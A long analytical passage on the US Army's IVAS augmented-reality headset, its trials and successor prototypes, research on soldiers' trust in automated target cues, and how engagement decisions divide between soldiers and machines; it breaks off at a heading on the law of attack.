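Between 2018 and 2025 the US Army developed three versions of IVAS, a headset built on many of these ideas. It shows the wearer images from night cameras, a shared map and the view from the rifle's sight. Soldiers who tried it in the field praised the map, but in the main trial they fought worse with the headset than with the goggles and phones they already had. Three companies are now building prototypes of a replacement, and no independent tester has yet published results for any of them.

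### From HoloLens to IVAS

IVAS began as a military version of Microsoft's HoloLens. In November 2018 the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025). The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) puts the planned purchase at 121,500 headsets.

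Besides the cameras and map, IVAS had a wireless link to a thermal sight on the soldier's rifle. At night, soldiers commonly aim with an infrared laser, which anyone with night vision can see. With IVAS, they could aim using the sight's picture in the headset, without giving off any light.

The Army tested each design on soldiers before starting the next. In late 2019, soldiers wore what was essentially a commercial HoloLens 2, with no protection against rough use. The Army told Janes that it had fixed most of the faults testers found, or would fix them before issuing the headset. In October 2020, paratroopers and Marines tested the first militarised version in navigation, reconnaissance, live firing and an attack on a trench. According to the U.S. Army's account, a medic was impressed that a colonel could now watch the battle "like never before". The Army expected to issue the headset in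 2021.

That December the Pentagon allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets, provided it fixed the problems from the October trial and checked the fixes before issuing the headsets. The next trial, in April 2021, included a 48-hour mission by a full company of soldiers. DOT&E left the detailed results out of its public report, but the press learned of a restricted edition. Roque reports in *US Army soldiers experienced physical side-effects using IVAS, Pentagon report finds* that soldiers had headaches, nausea and neck strain and could not complete essential combat tasks. The software also crashed at times. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft $22 Billion Army Goggles Still Aren't Combat-Ready* (2022) quotes the testers' view that IVAS had not yet proved able to serve "as a fighting goggle". The Army postponed its main trial from September 2021 to May 2022.

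### How much approval is enough

Shortly before that trial, the inspector general criticised how the Army was using soldiers' opinions. Auditors had reviewed the answers to 56 survey questions from April 2021. The public version of the audit has the percentages blacked out and shows only that soldiers' views were both positive and negative.

The auditors mainly complained that the Army had never decided how much approval from soldiers the headset needed before buying it. They warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use. The Army's acquisition chief called that figure misleading because it was a ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign countries. He also argued that soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses, and that tiredness, weather and habit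 affect their ratings.

He was right that ratings are an imperfect guide. They can exaggerate a loss of performance or, as in the tank-search experiment by Monfort and colleagues, hide one. But without a minimum set in advance, officials can blame any bad rating on soldiers' dislike of change. The auditors asked only that each programme set its own minimum. IVAS officials themselves told DoD OIG that soldiers would not use the headset if they did not love it.

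### The 2022 trial

In May and June 2022 an infantry company tested IVAS 1.0 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The soldiers carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with their current equipment. They also fired on three ranges, by day and by night, with each set of equipment. On one range they shot individually from fixed positions, on another they moved in pairs, and on the third they moved as a squad.

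DOT&E reports that the company was more successful in its missions with its current equipment than with IVAS. On the firing range for pairs, soldiers hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. The public summary gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unknown. The mission result is weak evidence because it compares one mission with two, and weather or a single bad decision could have changed the outcome. The shooting result is more reliable because soldiers used both sets of equipment on the same range, although they had probably practiced far more with their current equipment.

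More than half of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, including disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headaches, nausea, neck strain and tunnel vision. Stars and Stripes (2022), drawing on a leaked summary, reports that more than 80% of those who felt discomfort did so in under three hours. If both figures describe the same group, more than 40% of the company (0.8 × 0.5) had symptoms within three hours, on missions that lasted 72 hours.

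Doug Bush, by then the Army's acquisition chief, said the finding of "physical impairment" overstated the problem. The published results do not rule this out. Wearing any device on the helmet during a long mission can cause headaches and a sore neck, and the summary omits how many soldiers had symptoms with their usual goggles. Nausea and disorientation are harder to attribute to ordinary tiredness, and some users of commercial headsets also report them.

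Testers measured reliability in two ways: the average running time between failures that disabled the whole headset, and the average time between failures of an essential function. The second measure had not improved since the earlier prototypes. DOT&E describes the first as improving, but also says it was worse in this trial than in April 2021 and March 2022. Neither figure is public.

An average that sounds long may still be too short for a squad. If failures strike at random,

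chance that one headset lasts the mission = e^(−mission length ÷ average time between failures)

If the headsets averaged 500 hours between disabling failures, each would have an 87% chance of running for 72 hours without one. The chance that all nine headsets in a squad would do so is only 27%. A soldier whose headset failed would lose night vision and the map at the same time.

Leaders and soldiers in the trial also said that the headset "enhanced navigation and coordination of unit movements", according to Stars and Stripes. Yet they said it did not help them complete their mission, and they preferred their existing night-vision goggles and Nett Warrior, the phone on a leader's chest. These opinions are compatible because the older equipment lets a leader look at the map when it is useful and ignore it otherwise. IVAS put the map and the night view in one device, so soldiers who wanted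 the map in front of their eyes also had to accept the headset's poor picture in the dark.

The most surprising complaint was that soldiers could not tell friend from foe. Only leaders carry Nett Warrior, but every soldier with IVAS could share data within the company, so far fewer friendly soldiers should have been missing from the map. The public summary does not explain the problem. The night picture may have been too poor to identify a figure, or the symbols for friendly soldiers may have been late or out of place.

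### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

The Army bought 5,000 headsets of version 1.0 in 2022 and 5,000 of version 1.1 the next year. It planned to use version 1.2 to correct most of their faults. None of the three versions received a full independent evaluation. DOT&E decided it could not judge the effectiveness of even version 1.0, because that version differed from the one the Army would mass-produce.

| Version | Main changes | Testing |
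|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First version bought in quantity | Soldiers did better with existing equipment in 2022 |
| 1.1 | Better low-light camera and reliability | Maker's tests, but no operational test |
| 1.2 | New shape, narrower display | Tests run by the programme office; the Army cancelled the operational assessment |

The new shape involved a compromise on field of view. Designers had already decided to cut the display's field of view from 80 degrees to 70, and version 1.2 cut it to 60. If the picture kept the same shape, its area shrank by roughly half in all. A smaller view generally allows smaller and lighter optics, and 60 degrees was still wider than the 40 degrees of the Army's current binocular goggle. But soldiers had complained of limited peripheral vision with version 1.0, even though its display was also wider than the goggle's. One likely reason is that a wearer can see around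 a small goggle more easily than around a visor that covers much of the face.

In August 2024 two infantry squads tried version 1.2 at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state to help the programme office find out whether the headset suited their weapons, whether its cameras met the requirements and whether its network could support certain robots. DOT&E watched part of this assessment but did not count it as operational testing and published no results. A proper assessment was due in April 2025, but the Army cancelled it that month, when it approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril.

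Accounts of version 1.2 conflict, and the assessment that could have shown which was right was cancelled. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that the headset had improved sufficiently in low-light performance and reliability but cost too much to produce in large numbers (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*). Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office concluded that it had not adequately fixed the problems users reported, including poor performance in low light and weight on the helmet. Their report, quoted by Army Times, described the result as "less useful than legacy equipment" (*US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*, 2026).

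The cost argument is at least plausible. The Army had asked for $255 million to buy 3,162 of the new headsets, or about $81,000 each. At that price, equipping all 121,500 soldiers would have cost nearly $10 billion, not counting spare parts and support.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the cost of the programme at $1.8 billion. Nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions will go into storage, except for some that the Army may use for testing. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general, told Congress that the Army's requirements had led it to adopt immature technologies. In 2020, GAO had counted 15 critical technologies that the headset depended on. An Army engineering command considered them mature, but the Pentagon's research office rated the risk as high.

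### Three companies, three prototypes

The Army is using about 400 version 1.2 headsets as stand-ins while companies build prototypes for its successor programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command. In September 2025 it awarded Anduril $159 million and Rivet, a start-up, $195 million. UploadVR's *The US Army Will Test Hundreds Of Anduril & Rivet AR Headsets* reports that Rivet's contract covers 470 devices. Taylor reports that Elbit Systems of America received $120.5 million in March 2026.

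Anduril has shown EagleEye, its family of products, as a helmet with built-in electronics and a battery in the soldier's chest plate, which takes weight off the neck. Rivet's Hard Spec is a thick pair of smart glasses with a cable that runs around an ordinary helmet. Rivet's chief executive told Military Times that the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes to the Army, about 15% of the order. He wants the glasses to also show soldiers the steps of repair jobs they rarely do, which demands much less of night vision and aiming.

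An official told the trade newspaper Defense Daily that Elbit planned to deliver and test its prototypes during 2026 (*Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*). Elbit's design combines several sensors with positions and shared threat data in one display. No display can give soldiers certainty when the camera has too little detail to tell a rifle from a spade, although Elbit America (2026) promised in its announcement that soldiers would "act with absolute certainty".

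Such promises deserve caution because Microsoft made similar ones. In October 2022, it said IVAS would bring "enhanced soldier safety and effectiveness". The critical test report had already been written, but Microsoft had not yet received the results, so it may well have believed this. Anduril says the IVAS programme produced 260,000 hours of soldier feedback, which should help it avoid known mistakes. However, GAO criticised the programme for collecting feedback and then failing to use it adequately.

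### See-through glasses or a digital night view

Anduril's first-phase design used see-through glasses, developed with Meta and the eyewear maker Oakley, even at night. Barnett, the Anduril executive, told DefenseScoop that the design was a good way to check the company's hardware but not "the right solution for nighttime use". The government has approved a switch to a digital night display for the second phase.

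See-through glasses generally use a waveguide, a thin transparent plate that carries light from a tiny projector to the eye. They suit daytime use because the wearer sees the real world directly, and can still see it if the computer fails. The plate can only add light to the scene, so symbols may look faint against a bright sky.

In the dark, the wearer sees almost nothing through the see-through plate, so the display has to supply the whole picture. The plate loses much of the projector's light before it reaches the eye. Outside light, such as from a street lamp, also mixes with the camera image and weakens its contrast, and some of the display's light may leak forwards where an enemy could see it. These are general drawbacks of the technology, and Anduril has not published measurements showing which of them affected its design. IVAS also used a see-through display, and soldiers complained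 about its picture quality and low-light performance, though its cameras may have contributed as much to these problems as its optics.

Barnett emphasized that the replacement should weigh less and sit closer to the eye. Moving a device closer reduces the strain on the neck, because the same weight exerts half the turning force at half the distance from the neck's pivot. It also lets a lens of the same size fill more of the wearer's view. The new displays have "4K" resolution, normally 3,840 pixels across. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* specifies that the promised increase of almost 70% in field of view is horizontal.

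If Anduril is comparing its display with a 40-degree goggle, the new view would be about 68 degrees wide. Across that width, 3,840 pixels come to 56 per degree, close to the roughly 60 that normal eyesight can use. But the display cannot show detail that the camera did not record. A thermal camera with 768 pixels across, like the one in the earlier examples, would supply only 11 pixels per degree over the same width. The farmer at 200 metres would be about six pixels high, compared with ten in a 40-degree view.

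A wide view should help a soldier notice movement to one side, while a narrow one is better for seeing what someone is holding. Designers can offer both by adding a zoom or placing a sharper image in the centre. Anduril plans new cameras for the second phase, and their resolution will matter at least as much as the screens' resolution.

Anduril has also simplified the controls. Barnett said that some functions that used to take 21 button presses now take two, and that the wearer can quickly clear everything from the display. Yeh and colleagues found that clutter on a helmet display hid targets, so a quick way to remove it makes sense. But a soldier may overlook something behind the symbols before thinking to clear them.

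### What testers know about the new designs

Around the beginning of August 2026, soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment tried Anduril's first-phase equipment at the company's test site in Seattle. Barnett described the conditions as "field-like" and said the Rangers' comments would shape the second phase. Anduril still owned the devices, which were not formal deliveries under the contract. When DefenseScoop last reported on the test, that month, Anduril was waiting for the Army's permission to publish the Rangers' comments. Even if published, comments chosen by the manufacturer would be weak evidence, because they could show what some Rangers liked but not how often Rangers missed a target or took the headset off.

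Anduril is due to deliver 170 second-phase prototypes, and testing is due to begin in late January or early February 2027. According to Barnett, the Army could choose a design and award a production contract in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The decision would then come about eight to 20 months after testing starts.

Better evidence may come from the Army's brigades, which are to assess the prototypes repeatedly and send comments to the developers. GAO considers this good practice. DOT&E also intends to include the programme in its annual reports. For the results to be more useful than those from IVAS, testers would need to compare each design with current goggles and publish the scores.

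Outside the United States, published results of field trials with such headsets are scarcer still. One product, the Field Operator HUD from the Finnish company Distance Technologies, works inside and outside vehicles and can display information alongside existing night-vision goggles. NextGen Defense reports that field trials with NATO forces were due within months and that the company plans wider sales in 2027. The company says it refined the deliberately sparse display through repeated use in the field, but its announcement includes no measurements of user performance.

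### What the trials measured

The public results from IVAS cover comfort, reliability, mission success, shooting and soldiers' opinions. They do not show whether squad members understood the situation the same way. A company could fail a mission because half of its soldiers felt too ill to shoot straight, even if everyone knew where the enemy was. It could also succeed while some soldiers were badly mistaken about what lay ahead.

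Part of the trouble is how the programme used the term "situational awareness". The glossary in the inspector general's audit defines it as soldiers' ability to receive tactical information in conditions such as darkness, tunnels or towns. By that definition, the soldier behind the building in the invented village has situational awareness as soon as the false red symbol reaches him. Under Endsley's definition, he would also have to understand what it means, and he does not know that the armed man is a farmer.

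Comfort and reliability affect how much a squad can share. A soldier who takes off a headset because it makes her sick no longer sees new marks, but her squad may assume she still sees them. Soldiers' praise for navigation and coordination is indirect evidence that the map helped them share positions. Positions are the easiest part of the picture to share because they need little interpretation.

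The published findings also don't cover how soldiers handled threat labels drawn by software, although later designs are meant to rely on such labels. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anduril had planned to add its Lattice software to IVAS, and the company describes Lattice as able to detect, track and classify objects around the wearer. A headset that fits comfortably and shows an excellent night picture could therefore pass a repeat of the 2022 trial and still mislead its wearers about who is armed.

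Testers could measure agreement among soldiers with little extra equipment by using Endsley's method of pausing a mission and questioning each soldier separately. Asking nine squad members the same six questions at each of ten pauses would give 540 answers, and a second mission with ordinary goggles would provide a baseline. The testers could also falsely label one farmer as armed on the map, then record who believed the label, who corrected it and how long the correction took to reach the others.

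## When soldiers should trust the machine, and whether they do

If testers planted a false "armed" label on a squad's map, some soldiers would probably act on it and others would look again, depending partly on how much each of them trusts the software.

People often confuse trust with reliability and reliance. Reliability is the share of the machine's marks that are right in given conditions. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a mark without checking it. Trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as expecting an agent to help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Reliance also depends on how much time a soldier has, so she may check a detector's marks even though she trusts it, or follow a detector she distrusts because she has no time to check.

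*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) distinguished between trust, reliance and dependence in an experiment. People identified colours with an automated aid, whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People depended on the aid more when it was more reliable, yet the two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted it.

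That makes trust hard to measure. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically vary how good the machine is and count how often people follow it, which measures reliance rather than trust. Questionnaires ask about trust directly, but they can miss differences in performance. Monfort's participants reported similar trust in two kinds of faulty software but performed much worse with one of them.

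### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, while distrust, or undertrust, falls short of them. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, faults in the automatic tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that established practice favoured the automatic settings. As an example of undertrust, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

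Trust can be right on average but wrong at a given moment, so Lee and See add two more measures. Resolution is how finely trust varies with the machine's performance. A soldier who trusts a detector almost as much at 60% reliability as at 95% has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust matches a particular function or moment. The detector in the village was right about "person" and wrong about "armed", so a soldier should trust the first label more than the second. She should trust both less just after sunrise, when the ground warms to the temperature of people's clothes.

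Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire noticed 53% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers noticed 19%. A trusting temperament therefore does not seem to be the problem.

### When to check a cue

Checking a cue takes time, and time can be dangerous. A simple rule is to check when

chance that the cue is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong cue > cost of the delay

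Suppose the software is right nine times in ten. In an ambush, it puts a bracket on a gap in the trees. The soldier can drop behind a wall, which loses her a few seconds if the bracket is wrong. At a checkpoint, it labels a driver "armed". The soldier, standing behind a concrete barrier, can fire, but if the label is wrong, she will have shot an innocent person. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

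| | Ambush: take cover | Checkpoint: fire |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the cue is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of acting on a wrong cue | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected cost of not checking | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the delay | 5 | 20 |
| Decision | Act at once | Check |
| Check if the chance of error exceeds | 50% | 0.2% |

In the ambush she should follow the bracket even if it is wrong almost half the time, but at the checkpoint the software would have to be right 99.8% of the time before she could skip the check, so no single level of trust would suit both places. Nobody can put a value on a driver's life, but doubling or halving any one of these numbers leaves both decisions the same. Firing into the trees when villagers may be sheltering there would also call for a check, so the action matters as much as the place.

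The chance of error in the rule is the share of marks that are wrong at the soldier's location. In the village where one person in 100 was armed, about a third of even the better detector's "armed" marks were wrong.

The rule also assumes that a check would reveal the error. Suppose a quick second look at a grainy thermal image catches only one wrong label in five and never rejects a correct one. A label that passes still has about an 8% chance of being wrong, down from 10%, but the soldier may feel much surer than that. At the checkpoint she would need a different kind of check, such as asking the driver to show his hands.

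Soldiers need a separate rule for people the machine leaves unmarked. Lee and See describe research by Joachim Meyer that distinguishes acting on a machine's warning from relaxing when it gives none, and the two can deserve very different levels of trust. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) that designers set target-recognition software to mark liberally so that it misses few targets. In the village, the weaker detector's "armed" marks were right only 15% of the time, but only about one in 940 of the people it left unmarked was armed, not counting anyone the camera missed.

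### Why soldiers learn so little on patrol

To use the rule, a soldier has to know roughly how often the marks are wrong, which is hard to learn on patrol. If the software marks a man at 300 metres and he walks behind a house, nobody learns what he was carrying. The soldier mostly learns the truth about marks she checked, which are likely to be the ones she already doubted, so the errors she sees are not a representative sample. If she trusts the software and rarely checks it, she sees few errors. Lee and See note that people monitor a trusted machine less, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

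Rare errors make this worse. If one mark in 200 is wrong, a soldier who has found out whether 50 marks were right has a 78% chance of having seen no errors. For the checkpoint, she would need evidence that the error rate is below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 checked marks without an error.

Even a detector's long record may not apply to its next mark. Smoke, snow, distance and the clothes people wear change its reliability, sometimes within minutes, while trust changes slowly. Lee and See describe experiments in which people ran a simulated process plant. A fault's largest effect on trust was immediate, but some of the effect came later, and trust took time to recover. A model that included this delay explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in how much people used the automatic controls.

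A software update can suddenly make the detector's past record useless. A squad may have learned that its detector mistakes spades for rifles, and then an update fixes that error but introduces another. According to Lee and See, people cope fairly well with a fault they can predict, and a small erratic fault damages trust more than a large constant one. An update that improves the detector on average could therefore still make it harder to use for a few weeks.

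### How people respond to a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment with a military task, surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random.

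People changed their answers 23% of the time. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted about half of their answers, so they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most often. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The estimate for the top end is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Telling people that the AI had undergone extensive testing raised switching by less than two percentage points.

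Switching is sensible when the advice is correct, so it does not by itself show overtrust. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to want help. The share of switches that were right is a better sign of calibration. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most.

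*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found more deference in a different kind of task. In the first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. They briefly saw eight pictures, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot, which had described itself as fallible, then agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

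Participants who deferred to the robot had initially rated their confidence at 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. Deferring when unsure is reasonable if the adviser is competent, but these participants received no feedback, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was random. A soldier who never learns what the marked man was carrying is in much the same position.

### Cadets and serving personnel

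Future officers seem less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. About half of the advice was wrong, so cadets accepted roughly 8% of the wrong advice and civilians 18%.

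The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described it as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The two rates were almost equal for the civilians, so the cadets' trust had better resolution, in Lee and See's terms.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they did not test any training. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians had taken the survey in 2022, before chatbots made AI errors familiar to many people, which may also have affected the comparison. The cadets were answering a 12-minute survey for course credit, so their responses may not reflect how soldiers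 would behave on patrol.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates the problem because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had nothing to change. The 516 rounds counted for cadets almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519).

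In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 41 active-duty personnel, all formally trained in the task, search sonar images of the sea floor for threats during more than 24 hours without sleep. The analysis covers 36 of them. They worked one session without cues while alert and three with cues from software that missed some targets and marked some harmless objects. The software's behaviour stayed the same throughout.

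Participants used the cues fairly sensibly, and their accuracy with them held steady as they tired. But they did no better with the cues than when searching unaided while alert. They never searched without cues when tired, so the experiment can't show whether the cues protected them from fatigue or they would have coped without them.

Participants' trust fell over the day, although the software had not changed. They may have started with expectations that were too high, or tiredness may have made them judge it more harshly. Their confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right. That would matter on a long patrol, because a soldier decides whether to check a mark partly by how sure she feels.

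### Rejecting a useful aid

A soldier who sees the software mark a goat as a gunman may ignore it for the rest of the patrol. Lee and See report that a machine's worst behaviour shapes trust more than its usual behaviour, and that people who expect perfection may abandon a machine when they find it imperfect. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which an aid made mistakes on easy targets but none on difficult ones. Users trusted it less and relied on it less, even though the difficult targets were where they needed help. A goat is easy for a human to recognise, so the software's mistake is weak evidence of how well it finds a man lying among rocks.

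Rejection can reinforce itself, because a soldier who ignores the software gets fewer chances to see it succeed. Early failures also keep trust lower even after reliability improves. An army that issues an unfinished detector and promises to improve it later therefore risks creating distrust that better software may not undo.

Still, refusing a device may be good judgement. Soldiers who had used both IVAS and their older equipment preferred the older equipment, and they complained of headaches and a poor night picture with IVAS. Ignoring a detector whose "armed" marks are right 15% of the time would also be sensible in many situations. To tell undertrust from good judgement, testers need to know how reliable the software was in the conditions the soldiers faced.

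### What might help

Much of the evidence for training comes from aviation. Lee and See cite a study of pilots using a display that predicted other aircraft's paths. Pilots who knew the predictions were imperfect divided their attention better between the predictions and the raw data. In another study they cite, training helped air traffic controllers match their trust in a decision aid to the situations where it worked well.

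Training with deliberate failures would give soldiers experience with the machine's errors that they can't get on patrol. At one error in 200, a soldier would need to see about 4,000 marks to encounter 20 errors, but an instructor could plant 20 in an afternoon. The instructor would have to explain that the planted rate is higher than the real one, or soldiers would expect the machine to be worse than it is. The choice of errors also matters, because a spade labelled as a rifle gives soldiers practice in a useful check, but a goat labelled as a gunman may mostly make them contemptuous of the machine. None of the experiments above tested such a course on infantry.

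Armies could also show soldiers how accurate the software has been in each condition, as Lee and See recommend. A soldier might see, for example, that 61 of the last 90 "armed" marks made beyond 150 metres at dusk were right. The cadets' response to the adviser's test record suggests that some soldiers would use this information, though the young civilians largely ignored the record. Good figures would be hard to collect. If engineers have checked only ten marks made in snow and eight were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

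Newer designs also estimate the user's trust. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a display that compares this estimate with a score for the machine's trustworthiness and warns when the two diverge. Its trial had 15 participants, five in each of three scenarios, which is too few to show whether the display improves decisions. Explaining the machine's individual answers may do little to help users calibrate their trust. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which such explanations had no noticeable effect.

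The popular proposal to ask for the soldier's judgement before showing the machine's offers weaker protection than it seems to. Participants in all three advice experiments gave their own answer first, and Holbrook's still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. The experiments had no group that saw the machine's answer first, so judging first may have helped, though not enough. It also records what the soldier thought before she saw the label, so the squad can tell whether she confirmed it independently.

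If a headset hid every mark until the soldier had judged the scene, she would lose the time that cues save. Designers could instead show a person's location at once and add the label "armed" only after she had reported what she saw. The headset would still help her search, but she would have to judge for herself whether the person was armed. In an ambush even reporting might take too long, so she would need a way to skip it.

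There is some indirect evidence for letting wearers switch cues off. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes were much better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. Squads could similarly train without cues for part of each exercise. On patrol, a switch would also let a soldier turn off weapon labels in a village full of farm tools while keeping the brackets that show where people are.

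Soldiers may switch cues off at the wrong time, since Monfort's participants did not seem to notice how badly false alarms had affected them. A soldier who switches cues off in annoyance also stops seeing whether they improve, and her squad needs to know that they are off.

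## Who judges, and who decides to use force

A soldier who switches off weapon labels takes one judgement back from the software and leaves it others. An engagement, from noticing someone to checking the result of a shot, has at least six steps, and a person or a machine can do most of the work at each. In the invented village, they run like this:

1. Detect: pick out a warm upright shape beside the wall.
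2. Identify: work out that the shape is a man and that he is holding a spade.
3. Judge: decide whether the law and the squad's orders allow an attack on him, and whether one is necessary.
4. Choose a means: shout, wait, fire a rifle or call for something heavier.
5. Act.
6. Assess: check whom the shot hit and whether any threat remains.

The software did the first step and half of the second. The team leader finished the second step and did the third, so she kept her rifle down. The soldier behind the building had only the red symbol. If he had fired at it, the decision to fire would have been his, but no person would have identified the man as armed.

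### Levels of automation

In 2000 three human-factors researchers, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, published the usual way of describing such divisions of work, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. For selecting an action, the researchers used a scale of ten levels:

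| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
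| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

For weapons, the biggest change is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the weapon does not fire if the soldier is distracted, wounded or still thinking, whereas at level 6 it fires unless she objects in time.

The bracket in the village is at level 1 on this scale because it recommends no action. It is less harmless than that level suggests, because it automates much of the analysis, and the analysis can determine what the soldier does. If the squad's orders allow soldiers to fire on armed men near the wall, the word "armed" comes close to meaning "you may fire". A designer could truthfully say that the headset leaves every decision to the soldier, even though it automates the analysis on which the decision depends.

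### A display, a rifle sight and a drone

Three arrangements, one of which exists only as a company aim, divide the six steps differently.

| Step | Display that marks | SMASH rifle sight | Drone ordered by gaze and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software and soldier | Mainly the soldier | Soldier or drone |
| Identify | Software proposes a label | Soldier | Depends on the order |
| Judge | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, possibly before the drone finds the target |
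| Choose a means | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, or software that picks the drone |
| Act | Soldier | Software times the shot while the soldier holds the trigger | Drone |
| Assess | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, using the drone's video |

SMASH is a computerised sight made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, and armies have bought it largely to shoot down small drones. The soldier picks a target in the sight and locks on to it. Software then tracks the target and works out where the rifle must point. The soldier squeezes and holds the trigger, and the sight releases the shot only when the barrel lines up with the predicted point of impact.

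The calculation is hard for a person to do by eye. A bullet averaging 800 metres a second takes a quarter of a second to cover 200 metres, and in that time a drone crossing at 15 metres a second moves almost 4 metres. A wobble of 0.1 degrees in the barrel shifts the impact by another 35 centimetres.

On the ten-level scale, the sight is at about level 5, since it fires only with the soldier's continuing approval. This raises few doubts when the target is a drone, but the delay between pulling the trigger and firing matters when the target is a person. If a child runs behind the target while the soldier is holding the trigger, the soldier needs a few tenths of a second to notice and let go, and the sight may release the shot first. The tracker could also switch from one person to another if they cross paths. A sight that holds back badly aimed shots should send fewer stray bullets towards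 bystanders, but it doesn't affect whether the soldier chose the right person.

Companies developing headsets want to go further. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2026 that Anduril plans to let soldiers order drone strikes with their eyes and voice, using language models to turn speech into commands. Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, told Military Times that he wants to reach a point "where an agent and a robot can task each other". Neither company has fielded such a feature, and the Army has not announced a requirement for one.

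Anduril's more immediate pitch is for a display. *The battery for this next-gen headset is built into the ballistic plate* (Nieberg, 2026) describes how the company's EagleEye headset marks key people and places in the wearer's view with icons and tags. Anduril's Grant Hartanov told Nieberg that the company plans to supply special operators first and hopes the Army will adopt EagleEye later. He also mentioned "a full kill switch" but didn't explain what it would stop.

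Ordering a strike by gaze and voice adds several sources of error. A soldier looks at almost everything in view, so the software has to distinguish looking at someone from selecting him as a target. A small error in the gaze estimate is enough to select the man standing next to the intended one. Speech is also ambiguous. If two men are standing by a wall, "the one by the wall" could mean either, and a language model may pick one without asking the soldier.

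A confirmation step would help if it showed the soldier a picture of the selected man from the drone's own camera, so that she could check the selection. If the assistant only repeats "target by the wall, confirm", she will agree, because that is what she said. Even with a picture, her judgement can go out of date before the drone arrives. If the drone takes a minute, a man walking at 1.5 metres a second could be 90 metres away, perhaps among other people or with his hands up.

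### What the law asks of an attacker

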